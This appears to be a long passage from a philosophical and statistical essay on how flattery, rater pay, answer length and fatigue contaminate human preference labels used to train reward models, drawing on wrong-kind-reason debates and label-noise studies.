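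where $m$ is the answer's merit, $f$ is how flattering it is, and the two weights are what the model has to learn. In every training pair the better answer is one unit ahead on merit and one unit ahead on flattery, so its lead is $w_m + w_f$. The labels bear only on this sum. Because they all agree, the best fit would make the sum as large as possible, so the developer adds a common kind of penalty, on the squares of the weights. Say that this stops the sum at 2. For a given sum, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, and the model ends up with $w_m = 1$ and $w_f = 1$.

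The model then scores a plain, accurate answer ($m = 1$, $f = 0$) at 1 and an inaccurate answer that compliments the user twice ($m = 0$, $f = 2$) at 2.

In this example, the labels and the weights are the same whether the raters all judged on merit or all chose the answer that flattered them more. Conscientious raters would not have prevented the harm, because it comes from *confounding*, in which two features occur together and no one can tell from the data which one led to the approval.

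The raters' reasons would show in their labels only on pairs where the better answer is not the more flattering one. If one answer is plain and accurate and the other is inaccurate but includes two compliments, raters who judge on merit would choose the first, and raters who respond to flattery would choose the second. The flattered raters' labels would be wrong, and because their errors favour a certain kind of output, they would be ordinary systematic bias. A rater's reason therefore matters to a learner because it helps predict labels the rater has not given yet.

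Some philosophers might accept this description. McHugh and Way discuss a person who draws a conclusion that follows from her premises, but draws it because she thinks anything follows from them. They say she lacks sensitivity to whether the step is good, and mention that one could understand this sensitivity in terms of how she would reason in other circumstances. By analogy, judging on merit would be at least partly a matter of how a rater would label other pairs.

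This considerably weakens the argument from the four combinations. A defender can still say that knowing the raters' reasons tells a developer which pairs to collect, but a statistician can agree with that. The statistician has more trouble explaining why flattery in particular is a problem. If the better answers in a dataset were always both more accurate and clearer, the learner would be equally unable to tell accuracy from clarity. Yet few people would call approval of clarity contamination, because they think clarity is part of what makes an answer good. Treating flattery and clarity differently requires a view about merit, so the defender has to rely mostly on the argument from the true label.

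### Whether developers already have a standard

A critic can say that a developer has several ways to get a working definition of an error, none of which requires a theory of value. She can check whether approval measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity when they ask it of a test. For example, she might decide that a good answer about tenancy is correct, complete and easy to follow, and then check whether approval rises with these qualities or with something else, such as length. She can also have housing lawyers label a few hundred answers and count how often ordinary raters disagree with them, or write guidelines that tell raters to ignore compliments.

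A defender can reply that such standards sometimes need correcting. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the more thorough answer, and raters start to reward padding, the developer will rewrite the guidelines. If two lawyers disagree, she has to decide which one to believe. In both cases she relies on some idea of which answers deserve approval, and the guidelines and expert labels are attempts to capture that idea.

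This seems right, but it doesn't favour the fitting-attitude account. G. E. Moore held that goodness is a basic property that can't be explained in other terms. Someone who agrees with him can say that the true label records which answer is better, without mentioning attitudes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also accept that a thing is valuable if and only if it is fitting to value it. Followers of Moore and fitting-attitude theorists disagree about which of these two facts explains the other, but they can agree about the true label for any pair of answers and so count the same errors. The argument from the true label therefore shows that counting errors requires a standard of merit, but it doesn't settle what merit is.

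The account can draw attention to the attitude that a label expresses. A user may press the thumbs-up because she finds an answer funny, is grateful for it or trusts it, and a joke that merits amusement may not merit trust. A developer who pools these labels mixes judgements with different standards of correctness.

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, argues that even one attitude can be fitting in several ways. He imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, who is aesthetically admirable for her dress sense but not morally admirable, because she treats her assistants badly. He claims that there is no such thing as being admirable without qualification. If he is right, the question "Which story is better?" may have no single true label until the developer says in what respect.

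### The circularity objection

The account also faces the unsolved wrong-kind-reason problem. If its defenders can identify right-kind reasons only by appeal to goodness, they can tell a developer only that the true label is the approval an answer merits, and that an answer merits approval for whatever makes it good. This advice is circular and adds nothing to what she already knew.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, whom McHugh and Way quote, put the objection as a dilemma. If the theorist leaves fittingness unexplained, he has replaced value with a notion at least as troublesome. If he explains it, he is likely to say that an attitude is fitting when it matches the value of its object, which relies on the notion he set out to explain. Nye, in *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, similarly worries that without some further account the theorist may have nothing independent to say about which considerations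 bear on fittingness.

McHugh and Way accept that fittingness has no deeper normative explanation, but deny that this makes it obscure. If a demon will kill you unless you believe that the moon is made of cheese, you may seem to have a reason to believe it, but the belief is plainly not fitting. For beliefs, fittingness can't mean matching the value of the object, because the thing believed need not be valuable. People seem to grasp the notion independently of value, and to apply it in the same way to belief and admiration.

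How much the circularity matters depends on the account's purpose. Gerald Lang (2008), in *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, separates two tasks. A theorist has to sort reasons into the right and the wrong kind without mentioning value, and also has to answer the suspicion that ideas about value guided the sorting all along. A developer who isn't trying to define "good" can ignore that suspicion and use what she already knows about good answers. But she still has to sort the reasons, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

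### Ways to tell the two kinds of reason apart

Hieronymi's 2005 proposal is probably the easiest to turn into instructions for raters. Sharadin (2016), in *Reasons Wrong and Right*, explains it with the belief that a concert begins at eight. Forming this belief amounts to settling the question of whether it does. A dim memory that last year's concert began at eight bears on that question, so it is a reason of the right kind, although a weak one. A threat by criminals to torture your family unless you hold the belief is a strong reason, but of the wrong kind, because it bears only on whether holding the belief would be good.

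A rater who compares two answers is also settling a question, which the developer words. A compliment arguably bears on the question "Which reply do you prefer?", since a person may prefer a reply for being pleasant, but it doesn't bear on which reply would leave a tenant better informed about her rights. The bonus bears on neither question. But the test would not have caught the mistake about the robot hand, because those raters were answering the right question based on a false belief.

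Sharadin objects that some attitudes don't settle any question. Someone can conclude that Lara is generous and courageous without admiring her. Her generosity is still a right-kind reason to admire her, and an offer of payment from her benefactor is still a wrong-kind one. The objection is weaker when applied to a rater who answers a written question than to a user who presses the thumbs-up because she feels pleased.

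Sharadin also discusses Mark Schroeder's idea that the right-kind reasons for an attitude are the ones shared by everyone who has the attitude, just because they have it. A bonus is a reason only for the person who will receive it, and a compliment to the tenant pleases only the tenant. This suggests checking her approval by showing the answer she received to raters it doesn't address. Sharadin doubts that Schroeder can show that the shared reasons exist and coincide with the right ones. In practice, the check would also miss anything that sways all raters alike.

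Gerald Lang proposes a counterfactual test, on which a feature gives a right-kind reason only if it would still give a reason without the benefits of having the attitude. Without the demon's punishment, there would be no reason to admire him, and without the bonus, the paid rater would have no reason to approve the wrong answer. The obvious advice is to make raters' pay independent of their verdicts. Lang rejects the simpler rule that reasons must come from the object, because a benefit of the attitude can always be redescribed as a property of the object. For example, an answer that earns the rater a bonus has the property that approving it pays.

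The test works less well for flattery. The tenant enjoys reading the compliment whether or not she then approves of the answer, so her enjoyment isn't a benefit of approving. Lang discounts only the benefits of the attitude itself and allows that the pleasure of experiencing a thing may give reasons. If the compliment gives her any reason to approve, that reason seems to pass the test.

Sharadin's own solution relies on correctness. As McHugh and Way describe his views, a reason for an attitude is evidence that the attitude is correct, and an attitude is correct when it represents its object accurately. A developer could apply this by asking raters to describe an answer and then checking their descriptions. On this view, a doctor's assurance would count as a right-kind reason, contrary to Heuer's classification, because it is evidence that the answer is sound. But it is difficult to say how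 approval represents an answer. If it represents the answer as good, the account is circular again. The developer can avoid this by stipulating that approval represents an answer as correct and complete, but then her stipulation sets the standard for approval.

Kauppinen holds that an attitude is fitting if an ideal subject would endorse it, and that each kind of fittingness has its own ideal subject. This might be an impartial spectator for moral admiration and an ideal critic for aesthetic admiration. A designer who followed him would describe an ideal rater for each task and recruit people who resemble that rater. For the tenant's question, the ideal rater might be someone who knows housing law and doesn't care about praise.

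David Enoch has asked why anyone should defer to ideal subjects unless those subjects are better at detecting what is already true, in which case their responses don't determine the standard. Kauppinen answers that people idealise to solve practical problems, because acting on uncorrected attitudes gets them into trouble. On his view, the developer needs to know what goes wrong when people act on their first reactions to say who should judge the answers, but she doesn't need to know in advance which answers are good.

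McHugh and Way, who treat fittingness as basic, give a developer the least guidance. They define reasons in terms of good reasoning, which leads from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes, other things being equal. Presumably, reasoning from "it states the notice period correctly" to approval is good in this sense, and reasoning from "it will earn me a bonus" to approval is not. They conclude that the bonus is no reason to approve at all. But the developer must already know what merits approval to tell which reasoning is good.

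They do suggest where standards of fittingness come from, though they call the suggestion very speculative. A belief that there is beer in the fridge tends to lead to further attitudes, such as an intention to get a glass, and whether these are fitting normally depends on whether the belief is true. They suggest that this is why truth is the standard for belief. Something similar might apply to the tenant's approval, since she is likely to act on an answer she approves of. Warmth would then count in the answer's favour if it helps an anxious reader take in the notice period, but not if it only makes her less likely to check it.

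## The view that incentives are reasons to report approval, not to approve

McHugh and Way conclude that a bonus is no reason to approve of an answer. Allan Gibbard, Derek Parfit and John Skorupski have similarly denied that a bribe or a threat can be a reason for an attitude. On their view, the demon's threat gives you a reason to want to admire him and to try to make yourself admire him, perhaps by visiting a hypnotist, but no reason to admire him. Gertken and Kiesewetter point out that this view would dissolve the wrong-kind-reason problem, because the demon would no longer be a counterexample to the claim that the admirable is what people have sufficient reason to admire.

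### Why an incentive might not be a reason for an attitude

Persson's *Primary and Secondary Reasons* starts from Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the reward for believing would be eternal. Someone who accepts this argument can't respond to it simply by believing. He can want to believe, and then go to mass or look for evidence. But a person who thinks that nature shows signs of design can move straight to believing that God exists, because she sees the evidence as supporting that belief.

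Persson calls a reason for an attitude *primary* if a person could respond to it directly with that attitude, seeing the reason as justifying it. A *secondary* reason for an attitude is a primary reason for wanting to have the attitude. If a demon will punish you unless you desire a saucer of mud, you can reason from his threat to wanting the desire, but not to desiring the mud. Persson adds that if the threat were a reason to desire the mud, it would be a very strong one, and frightened people would acquire the desire easily.

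Way (2012), in *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason*, argues for the same conclusion from the fact that reasons transmit. There is often reason for one action or attitude because there is reason for another, as when a reason to catch a train is also a reason to find out when it leaves. Way observes that supposed wrong-kind reasons transmit very differently from other reasons. Suppose you have evidence that your lease ends in June. This is also a reason to believe that the lease will be over by July, but it is no reason to take a pill that would make you believe that it ends in June. Now suppose you are instead offered money for believing that it ends in June. The offer is a reason to take the pill, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to believe anything about July. Way explains this difference by arguing that the offer is a reason to want the belief and to bring it about, not a reason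 for the belief itself.

Rowland (2014), in *Dissolving the wrong kind of reason problem*, argues that three plausible claims can't all be true:

- A demon's threat means that you have a reason to admire him for his own sake.
- A consideration is a reason to do or feel something only if someone could do or feel it for that reason.
- If a feature of one thing is a reason for you to admire it for its own sake, then, other things being equal, the same feature is a reason for you to admire anything else that has it.

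Suppose first that the reason to admire the demon is the punishment itself. Rowland argues that the punishment could not be anyone's reason for admiring him for his own sake. Someone seems to contradict herself if she claims to admire the philosopher John Rawls for his own sake, but only because admiring him will help her become as successful as he was. So the first claim conflicts with the second.

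One could reply that the threat turns some other feature of the demon, such as his power, into a reason to admire him. In response, Rowland imagines an evil cat in another world that has the same power and threatens the people there. By the third claim, you would have a reason to admire the cat too, which seems absurd. Similarly, if the bonus turned an answer's neat layout into a reason for the paid rater to approve of it, he would have the same reason to approve of an identical answer on a day when the contractor paid no bonus.

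Rowland gives up the first claim because there is a good explanation of why it seems true. People have very strong reasons to want to admire the demon, and they mistake these for reasons to admire him. Likewise, if a demon threatened to punish you for not immediately turning into a killer whale, many people would say you had a reason to turn into one, although you couldn't.

### The reply that the denial is unmotivated

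Way reports that many who press the wrong-kind-reason problem find this solution unmotivated. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that the threat is a reason to want to admire the demon, but think it is also a reason to admire him. According to Persson, they ask why the value of having an attitude can't be a reason to have it, when the value of doing something can be a reason to do it.

Persson answers that people control their actions in a way they don't control their attitudes. They can act at will, so a reason to want to do something they can do is also a reason to do it. But they can't desire or believe something just because they want to, and must look for other reasons that would support the attitude.

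Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also describe a courtier who has good reasons to be angry with the queen but is afraid of enraging her. If his fear gave him a reason only to want not to be angry, he might stay angry while wishing in vain that he weren't. Persson thinks experience supports his own view here, because if the courtier wants badly enough to stop being angry, he will try not to think about what the queen did, and he will probably succeed.

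The weakest point in the sceptics' case is probably the claim that a reason must be one that somebody could act on. Gertken and Kiesewetter mention Mark Schroeder's example of a surprise party waiting for you at home. The party seems to be a reason to go home, but you can't go home for that reason without knowing about the party, and then it is no longer a surprise. If Schroeder is right, a demon's threat could still be a reason to admire him even though nobody can admire him because of it. Rowland defends the sceptics' claim by arguing that a reason nobody could follow couldn't guide anyone or serve as advice. The dispute may also be partly verbal, since Persson grants that in everyday speech the threat is a reason to desire the mud.

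It matters less for raters, because in the philosophers' examples the incentive is for a state of mind. The demon demands admiration. In another well-known case, a billionaire offers you a reward for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you drink it. A contractor can't see whether a rater approves of an answer, so he pays the bonus if the rater presses the thumbs-up, and only then. Even someone who thinks the demon's threat is a reason to admire him can therefore agree that the bonus is a reason to report approval, not to approve.

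### Misreports and unmerited approval

Recording a label is an act, and money is an ordinary reason to act. Gertken and Kiesewetter note that talk show hosts discuss worthless questions for money all the time. The money is a good reason to discuss such a question, but it doesn't make the question worth discussing. Gertken and Kiesewetter conclude that it would be quite implausible to deny that there are wrong-kind reasons for actions. In the same way, the bonus is a real reason to press the thumbs-up but doesn't affect whether the thumbs-up is the correct response. So if the sceptics are right about attitudes, the paid rater still has a wrong-kind reason, but it is a reason to click rather than to approve.

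This view has a practical advantage. If a thumbs-up is a report that the rater approves, we can say whether it is accurate without a theory of merit. A paid rater who thinks an answer is bad but gives it a thumbs-up has misreported his opinion, even if the answer is excellent. If he hasn't read the answer, he may have no opinion to report. The tenant who enjoyed the compliment reports her opinion accurately, but the answer doesn't merit her approval, and we do need a standard of merit to say that her label is wrong.

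Errors can therefore enter either when a rater forms an opinion or when he records it. Suppose that raters compare pairs of answers and prefer the worse one in a share $\alpha$ of comparisons. Independently of this, they record the opposite of their preference in a share $\beta$. The flip rate is then

$$\rho = \alpha(1 - \beta) + \beta(1 - \alpha),$$

because a rater who misreports a mistaken preference gives the right label by accident. If raters form the wrong preference 25% of the time and misreport 10% of the time, the flip rate is 30%. If they form the wrong preference 10% of the time and misreport 25% of the time, it is also 30%. But if the developer could get everyone to report honestly, the flip rate would fall to 25% in the first case and to 10% in the second.

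Payment can also change what a rater thinks. Persson says that people who want to have an attitude can look for primary reasons to have it. A rater who wants the bonus but dislikes lying might look for merits in the answer until he approves of it. He might notice the clear layout and never check the notice period. His label would be an honest report of an opinion he formed badly, so a developer who treated all errors by paid raters as misreports would be wrong about this one.

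### Four sources of contamination

Payment and flattery can produce approval that an output's merit doesn't explain, but so can raters' preference for long answers and the mistakes they make when tired.

| Source | What it is | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for approvals | A reason to press the button | The label doesn't match the rater's opinion. |
| Flattery | A cause of liking, arguably not a reason | The label matches an opinion that the answer doesn't merit. |
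| Length | Fallible evidence that an answer is thorough | The rater tries to judge merit but relies on a misleading sign. |
| Fatigue | A cause of mistakes, not a reason | The rater misreads an answer or presses the wrong button. |

Two examples show the difference between a cause and a reason. Persson imagines that you tell him you have just had an ice cream, and he then wants one too. Your remark prompts his desire, but he sees the desire as justified by how delightful an ice cream would be. Rowland imagines someone who is annoyed that the post is late, particularly because he hasn't had his coffee. The missing coffee explains his annoyance, but it isn't his reason for being annoyed.

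Flattery may work like the missing coffee. The compliment puts the tenant in a good mood, and she then finds the answer convincing. Asked why she approved of it, she might say that it stated the notice period clearly. But she might instead think that a chatbot able to recognise a perceptive question probably knows the law. In that case the compliment is her reason for approving, although a bad one. Persson allows for bad primary reasons, as when someone admires the demon because he finds such effective punishment admirable. Persson also doubts that anything in the content of a reason reliably shows whether it is primary or secondary. A developer who finds a compliment in an answer therefore can't tell from the text alone what part it played in a user's approval.

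**Length** is easier to treat as a reason. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so the length of an answer is some evidence that it is thorough, and thoroughness bears on how good it is. A rater who reasons in this way has a right-kind reason, and she makes a mistake only when the extra length is padding. (Some raters may just like long answers, as others like compliments.)

Fatigue isn't a reason to approve of anything. A tired rater may have a reason to finish quickly, but that, like the bonus, is a reason for an act. When she simply overlooks a wrong date, her tiredness explains the mistake as a cause, the way too much weight explains why a bridge collapsed.

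"Wrong-kind contamination" therefore covers several different things. Payment involves a wrong-kind reason, but typically a reason to click rather than to approve. Length can contaminate feedback through a right-kind reason, and fatigue can do so without any reason to approve. The sources are alike only in that each can lead raters to record approval that the output's merit doesn't explain. The term "reason of the wrong kind" was already ambiguous in philosophy before anyone applied it to feedback. Gertken and Kiesewetter distinguish at least three meanings and argue that each comes with its own problem.

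### The argument from remedies

The differences between these sources might still matter to a developer who wants better labels. Suppose a contractor pays two groups of raters per label. The first group hurries to earn more, and when in doubt picks the answer that looks more substantial. The second group reads everything carefully but likes long answers. When two answers are equally good, both groups choose the longer one 65% of the time, and their labels match on every other pair.

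Now the contractor switches to paying by the hour. The first group has time to read and chooses the longer of two equally good answers only half the time. The second group still chooses it 65% of the time. A simple formula for the chance of choosing the longer answer covers both groups:

$$P(\text{longer}) = 0.5 + hs + t.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the contractor pays per label and 0 if he pays by the hour, $h$ is the effect of hurrying, and $t$ is the effect of taste. The first group has $h = 0.15$ and $t = 0$, and the second has $h = 0$ and $t = 0.15$. While the contractor pays per label, the developer can tell from the data only that $h + t = 0.15$. To find out how much each contributes, the developer has to vary the pay or learn about the raters in some other way.

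This limits the argument from identical data but doesn't refute it. The groups are equivalent for a developer training on labels she already has, but not for one deciding how to collect the next batch. A defender of the statistical view can accept both points.

The groups' labels also differ in how well they predict what other people will like. The first group's preference for length disappears when the raters have time to read, so it is a poor guide to what users will like if they read at leisure. Many users may share the second group's taste. Two identical reward models could therefore differ in how well they predict users' approval, depending on whose labels went into them. The statistician can describe this too, since it is an ordinary question of whether a sample represents the population of interest.

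The philosophy seems to add little to a causal model of the rater here. The formula has terms for pay, hurry and taste, but none for reasons. The first group might instead have picked long answers because small print made careful reading difficult. If the contractor then enlarged the print, the same formula would apply, with print size in place of pay. The argument depends only on the distinction between the labels a developer observes and the labels she would observe if she changed something, which is basic to causal modelling. The philosophical categories are also too coarse to guide the choice of remedy. Flattery and fatigue may both be causes and not reasons, but rest breaks would help with fatigue, while the obvious remedy for flattery is to remove compliments before raters see the answers.

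The categories can still help a developer decide what to put into the model. A third group might choose the longer answer 65% of the time because its members believe long answers are more thorough. If the developer shows them that the extra length in these answers is mostly padding, their reason for preferring length no longer applies, and their labels should change. The same information would probably do less to change the second group's taste, and the first group would still have the same incentive to hurry. A developer who thinks of raters as having reasons would think to test this and to ask raters for their opinions separately, when no bonus depends on the reply. But a psychologist who included beliefs and incentives in a causal model could design the same tests without having read Persson.

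A causal model can't show whether the second group's preference for longer answers is an error, because that depends on whether length makes an answer better for its readers.

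## Does incentive-driven approval average out?

Some errors caused by incentives cancel out as labels accumulate, such as those of raters who click at random to collect a fee. But an incentive can also lead raters to favour longer answers, popular answers or every answer they see, and those errors don't cancel out. If they did, a developer would have little need for a causal model of her raters.

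### The condition for randomness

Suppose raters judge a pair of answers on merit with probability $\eta$, and otherwise choose in whatever way the incentive leads them to. If A wins a share $p$ of the choices made on merit and a share $q$ of the others, its recorded share is $p' = \eta p + (1-\eta)q$. Its margin over an even split is then

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = \eta\,\bigl(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr) + (1-\eta)\bigl(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr).$$

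The term with $p$ is A's honest margin, scaled down. The term with $q$ comes from the incentive, and collecting more labels doesn't shrink it. It disappears only if $q$ is one half, so incentive-driven choices average out if, on every pair, the incentive makes raters equally likely to choose either answer. Raters must also choose independently, since a hundred raters who copy the same coin toss provide no more evidence than one.

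If $\eta$ is also the same for every pair, the errors are uniform, with a flip rate of $(1-\eta)/2$, and the developer can correct for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the careless rater this way in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The rater judges each pair carefully with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random with equal odds. They adopt this as a simplification and don't test it.

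### Pay per item

Paying raters per item rewards speed. A rater who doesn't read the answers can't favour any kind of answer. Even if he always clicks on the left one, his choices meet the condition as long as the developer shuffles the positions. But a hurried rater probably notices some features of the answers, such as their length, their bullet points or a confident opening line.

In the earlier pair, A is better by 0.8 and wins 69% of comparisons on merit, or 61% if 40% of raters choose at random. If B is longer and the 40% are instead hurried raters who choose the longer answer 80% of the time, A's share falls to just over 49% and B comes out ahead. If A were the longer answer, its share would rise to 73%, so the labels reward length in both cases.

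The damage depends on how many raters hurry. If only 10% hurry and all of them choose B, A still gets 62% of the vote, but B could win if the other raters favored A by a smaller margin.

### A bonus for matching other raters

Some crowdsourcing schemes score raters by comparing their labels with other people's, which avoids paying an expert. A rater who earns a bonus for matching a colleague does best to report the label she expects the colleague to give. If she prefers B but thinks most people prefer A, she should report A. If every rater could predict the majority perfectly, A's share of the labels would rise from 69% to 100%. The reward model would still rank the right answer first, but it would greatly overestimate that answer's modest lead.

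Raters can also earn the bonus without reading the answers. Two careful raters who label A and B honestly will agree only 57% of the time, but raters who all pick the longer answer will always agree. Once everyone does this, no rater gains by returning to honest labels, because an honest rater would choose B, the longer answer, only 31% of the time and would miss the bonus otherwise. Any other feature that raters can spot at a glance would work as well as length. On such pairs $q$ is 0 or 1, so the errors are not random at all, and the developer may mistake the high agreement for quality.

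This prediction is based on the incentives rather than observed behavior. Raters who can't talk to each other may not settle on the same feature, and many may label honestly.

### Pay to approve everything

A bonus for every approval has no effect on a forced choice between two answers. The rater must pick one and reject the other, and he earns the same whichever he picks. The bonus also cancels if it adds a constant $c$ to every answer's score, because

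$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B.$$

Incentive-driven approval doesn't average out in single ratings or thumbs-up data. In the earlier example, where the bonus led raters to approve 30% of the answers they would otherwise have rejected, the answers kept their order only because the same bonus applied to all of them. Suppose one answer deserves approval from 60% of raters and another from 70%, but only the raters of the worse answer earn the bonus. Its approval rate rises to 72%, which puts it ahead. A developer who pools a contractor's ratings with thumbs-up clicks from unpaid users could easily misrank answers this way. If the bonus is large enough that raters approve everything, the ratings contain no information about quality, however many the developer collects.

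### What random errors do to a reward model

Several researchers have reversed preference labels at random to see how much error a reward model can tolerate. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

Shen and colleagues' detailed results are less reassuring. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. A model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As label errors increased, the predicted chance that the better answer wins also moved towards 50%. Accuracy doesn't measure this shift because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much.

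In a later experiment, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) trained two reward models on a public dataset of comparisons, reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average gap in reward between the preferred and the rejected answer halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. (By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.8 should halve at about 24%.) Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice the gap shrinking.

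Wu also found that random labels don't necessarily produce random scores. Reversing half the labels removes any preference for long or short answers from the data, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. The model can't have learned this from the labels, so the tendency presumably comes from the model itself or the training procedure.

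Other results fit the same pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a score of 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when a quarter of the training labels were random. The score was 0.757 when half were random, which is roughly like reversing 25% of the labels, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were random.

Direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a reward model, seems less tolerant of reversed labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that its quality fell steadily as they reversed between 10% and 30% of the labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports rapid drops when the chance of a reversal depended on features of the item, including length.

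Errors on close calls may be especially harmful. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, almost no signal remained, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact. But Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, a flip rate of 100%, and the theorem of Menon and colleagues protects the majority verdict only when the flip rate is below one half. A hurried rater who guesses on close calls gets half of them right. The experiment therefore shows how much harm systematic reversal of close calls can do, not the effect of guessing.

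In all these experiments, the researchers chose which labels to corrupt, so the results show how random errors affect a reward model, but not whether the errors that incentives produce are random.

### Finding the errors afterwards

A developer might instead try to find the wrong labels and remove them. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on this. Suppose she knows the true gap $d$ between two answers, and a single label is as likely to be reversed as not. Whatever test she uses to decide whether it was reversed, she will be wrong with probability at least

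$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}.$$

Honest raters choose the worse answer 31% of the time when the gap is 0.8, and less than 1% of the time when it is 5. So she can identify reversed labels only where the right answer is already clear.

Their own method gives full weight to labels that match the fitted model's predictions and discounts or even reverses those that strongly conflict with them. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed, its win rate did not fall as that share rose. Their guarantee, which they prove for a simpler linear model, requires an initial fit that already points in the right direction. If most raters pick the longer answer to earn a matching bonus, the initial fit may favour length too, and the method could then discount or reverse the honest minority's labels.

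### Monitoring raters and paying for care

The other option is to prevent the errors. Liu and colleagues ask how a company can tell whether a rater is careful, and how it should pay him. The usual check is to have an expert relabel some of the rater's pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert, in which the rater labels some pairs twice and the company counts how often he agrees with himself.

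In their model, both checks have a pass rate of

$$P(\text{agreement}) = \frac{1 + k\eta}{2},$$

where $\eta$ is still the share of pairs the rater judges carefully and $k$ measures how informative the check is. For an expert check, $k$ is the average of $4(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that a careful rater and the expert choose A. For a self-check, $k$ is $1 - \delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful rater contradicts himself.

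Suppose every pair is like A and B, so that careful raters and experts choose the better answer 69% of the time. Then $k$ is 0.14 for the expert check. A rater who is careful on 90% of pairs agrees with the expert 56% of the time, and one who is careful on 60% agrees 54% of the time, so it takes very many pairs to tell them apart. If careful raters contradict themselves only 1% of the time, $k$ is 0.98 for the self-check, and the two raters pass it 94% and 79% of the time.

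Liu and colleagues use preference probabilities estimated from real datasets to calculate that even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 pairs per rater on three of the four datasets they studied. If a rater labels a thousand pairs a week, paying experts to check the work may have little advantage over paying them to do the labelling.

The self-check's advantage depends on careful raters choosing consistently. If a careful rater's choice between A and B is a fresh draw each time, with a 69% chance of A, she will agree with herself only 57% of the time. Then $k$ is 0.14 for the self-check as well, and it has no advantage. Some evidence suggests that raters' preferences are weak. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then, on some trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if it were their choice. They failed to notice on 91% of these trials, and some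 went on to justify a choice they hadn't made. This makes a 1% rate of self-contradiction look optimistic, although failing to notice a swap isn't the same as choosing differently the second time.

A self-check also can't detect a consistent bias. A rater who always picks the longer answer agrees with himself every time, so he passes more easily than a careful rater who sometimes changes his mind. The model doesn't cover him because its careless raters choose at random. If a company paid raters for self-consistency, it would reward always picking the longer answer.

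Liu and colleagues then compare a fixed bonus for raters who pass a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the share of consistent labels. They measure the company's loss under each scheme relative to an ideal in which it can observe raters' care directly. With $n$ checked pairs, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the bonus and $1/n$ under proportional pay, and no scheme can make it shrink faster than $1/n$. Going from 100 checked pairs to 1,000 therefore cuts the loss about fourfold under the bonus and tenfold under proportional pay.

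The loss arises because raters dislike risk, and a careful rater can still fail the check by bad luck. If raters cared only about their average pay, a proportional scheme would reach the ideal with any number of checks. These results come from theorems and simulations, not trials with paid raters, and they concern only how much care raters take. Liu and colleagues contrast their model with one by Hao and Duan, in which raters misreport on purpose to pull the result towards their own interests. Paying raters better for their attention wouldn't remove such errors.

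### How consistent real raters are

The most direct evidence about real ratings comes from *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should check whether a rating reflects any preference before working out how to combine ratings. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters who must score every item have a similar incentive.

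They searched two datasets with 100-point scales for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). However, about half of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM were different replies to the same prompt, which a rater may have good reason to score differently.

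In the 44 clearest cases, the same rater scored an identical reply from the same model twice, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | One rater gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. | Exclude the rating or give it less weight. |
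| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54. | Ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution. |
| Measurement failure | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1. | Fix the task or screen the raters. |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85. | Use the rating for training. |

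The researchers sorted the ratings by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the table doesn't show how common each type is in the whole dataset.

PluriHarms compared prompts that made the same request in different words. On three such pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. On four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful, but 8% of the time raters scored it as less harmful than the other by more than 15 points.

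None of this shows that the errors favour one side, since a rater who gives a greeting 10, 50 and 100 could be adding random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors are not random, because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. The correlation between raters' inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. They also report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

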